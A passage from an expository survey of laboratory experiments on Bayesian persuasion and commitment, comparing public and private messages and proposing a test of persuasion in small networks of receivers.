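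The outlets in this experiment follow fixed probabilities, so it tests how people share and interpret biased news but not how a sender would exploit them. Pogorelskiy and Shum point out that other experiments on voters who talk, including those by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv and by Berno Buechel and Lydia Mechtenberg, use versions of cheap talk. Those experiments therefore study whether people tell each other the truth, which most models of persuasion in networks assume.

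### Do people respond to commitment?

The theory also assumes that senders use commitment well and that receivers understand what the sender has committed to. Quyen Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017) reports a study in which 84 participants played 80 paid rounds, with senders choosing among four ready-made experiments. The theory correctly predicted receivers' behaviour in 91 percent of rounds. Senders chose the best experiment more often than any other, and chose it more often as they gained practice.

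Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, gave senders more freedom and varied how committed they were. A sender first announces a rule for sending messages. She then learns the state and can secretly revise the rule. The receiver's message comes from the announced rule with a known probability, which measures the sender's commitment, and otherwise from the revised rule. In some versions the sender can lie, and in others she can only conceal the state.

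The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects in the two versions. If a software company can lie, commitment makes it more informative, because without commitment its messages are cheap talk. If the company can only conceal the state, commitment makes it less informative. Without commitment, it ends up revealing everything, because the customer takes silence to mean that the software is bad. With full commitment, the two versions should give the same result.

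Fréchette and colleagues found that greater commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie, and less when they could only conceal information. Receivers paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to determine the message they received. But under full commitment, senders who could lie revealed less than the theory predicts, and senders who could only conceal revealed more.

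Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to senders they call *commitment blind*, who behave as if they had no commitment even when they do. In the one-customer example, such a company would never make a sale if it could lie, and would sell only good software if it could not. The network results assume a much more skilful sender, who solves the harder problem of sending correlated messages to many receivers, so they are better read as limits on what a sender can achieve than as forecasts of what an ordinary sender will do.

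### Private messages work less well than they should

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, ran experiments on a game in which a committed sender faces two receivers. Each receiver decides whether to invest without knowing whether the state is good or bad, and the sender wants both to invest. In one version, each receiver gains more from investing if the other also invests, and in the other version, each gains less. The theory predicts that public messages work better in the first version and private ones in the second. A computer played the sender in the first experiment, and participants played the sender in the second.

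Receivers followed between 78 and 90 percent of the recommendations the theory says they should follow. When the sender recommended investing too often to be credible, receivers followed the recommendation 66 percent of the time. So receivers responded to the sender's design, but less sharply than the theory predicts.

Public messages beat private ones by more than predicted in the first version and matched them in the second, where private messages were predicted to do better. Ziegler gives two reasons. Behaviour was more erratic after private messages, which require a receiver to think about what the other was told. Receivers also later invested less if they had got bad advice privately while the sender steered the other receiver away from the investment, but not if they had got the same bad advice publicly. Participants playing the sender chose public messages 55 percent of the time, and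 more often in the first version than in the second.

Even if both experiments had the same amount of noise, it would hurt the company's private experiment more than its public one, because the private experiment persuades exactly as many customers as it needs. Suppose each encouraged customer adopts only with some probability, independently of the others, and every discouraged customer refuses. The table shows the company's overall chance of success with nine isolated customers, a critical mass of five and a prior of 1/3.

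| Chance that an encouraged customer adopts | Public message | Private, five encouraged in the bad state | Private, best group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 (five) |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (six) |
| 78% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.67 (seven) |

At 90 percent, the original private experiment is barely better than a public message, although the company recovers part of its advantage by encouraging six customers. At 78 percent, even the best group size gives the company almost no advantage. The circle has the same weakness, since the company also ends up with exactly five adopters there. If receivers are this erratic, the choice of network matters much less to the sender, because networks differ mostly in how well they let the sender use private messages.

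In Ziegler's experiment, unlike in the software example, the receivers care about each other's choices and the sender has no critical mass to reach. The experiment is therefore evidence on whether people follow private recommendations, but not on how much a company that needs five adopters out of nine would gain from private messages.

Ziegler also found that receivers updated their beliefs nearly as Bayes' rule requires, whereas Pogorelskiy and Shum's voters largely ignored the bias of their sources. This may be because Ziegler's receivers had a single recommendation to interpret, while the voters could see several items from different sources. That explanation would fit Enke and Zimmermann's finding that mistakes appear as the number of messages grows. If it is right, people who do well with one message from a sender might do worse once they also see their neighbours' messages.

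### The experiment that is missing

There does not seem to be a direct test of the theory yet. Such a test would need a sender who commits to an experiment and receivers who share their messages before acting. Ziegler's receivers do not pass messages to each other, and the network experiments have no sender trying to persuade participants.

The nine-customer example would be expensive to test first because it would require many groups. The predicted probabilities of success are 8/9 for the four pairs and 14/15 for the circle. If every group played once, researchers would need about 640 groups on each network for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small at the 5 percent significance level.

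The group of four would be much cheaper to test. When Ann, Bob and Carla form a line and Dan has no links, the theory predicts that the sender succeeds with probability 5/6. Adding a link between Carla and Dan raises the predicted probability to 1. About 40 groups on each network would be enough to detect that difference if people behaved as predicted, but more would be needed if they were as erratic as Ziegler's receivers. A computer could first play the sender, using the best experiment for each network, so that the result depended only on the receivers. Researchers could then let participants choose from a short list of experiments, as Nguyen did, to see whether senders notice that the extra link helps them.
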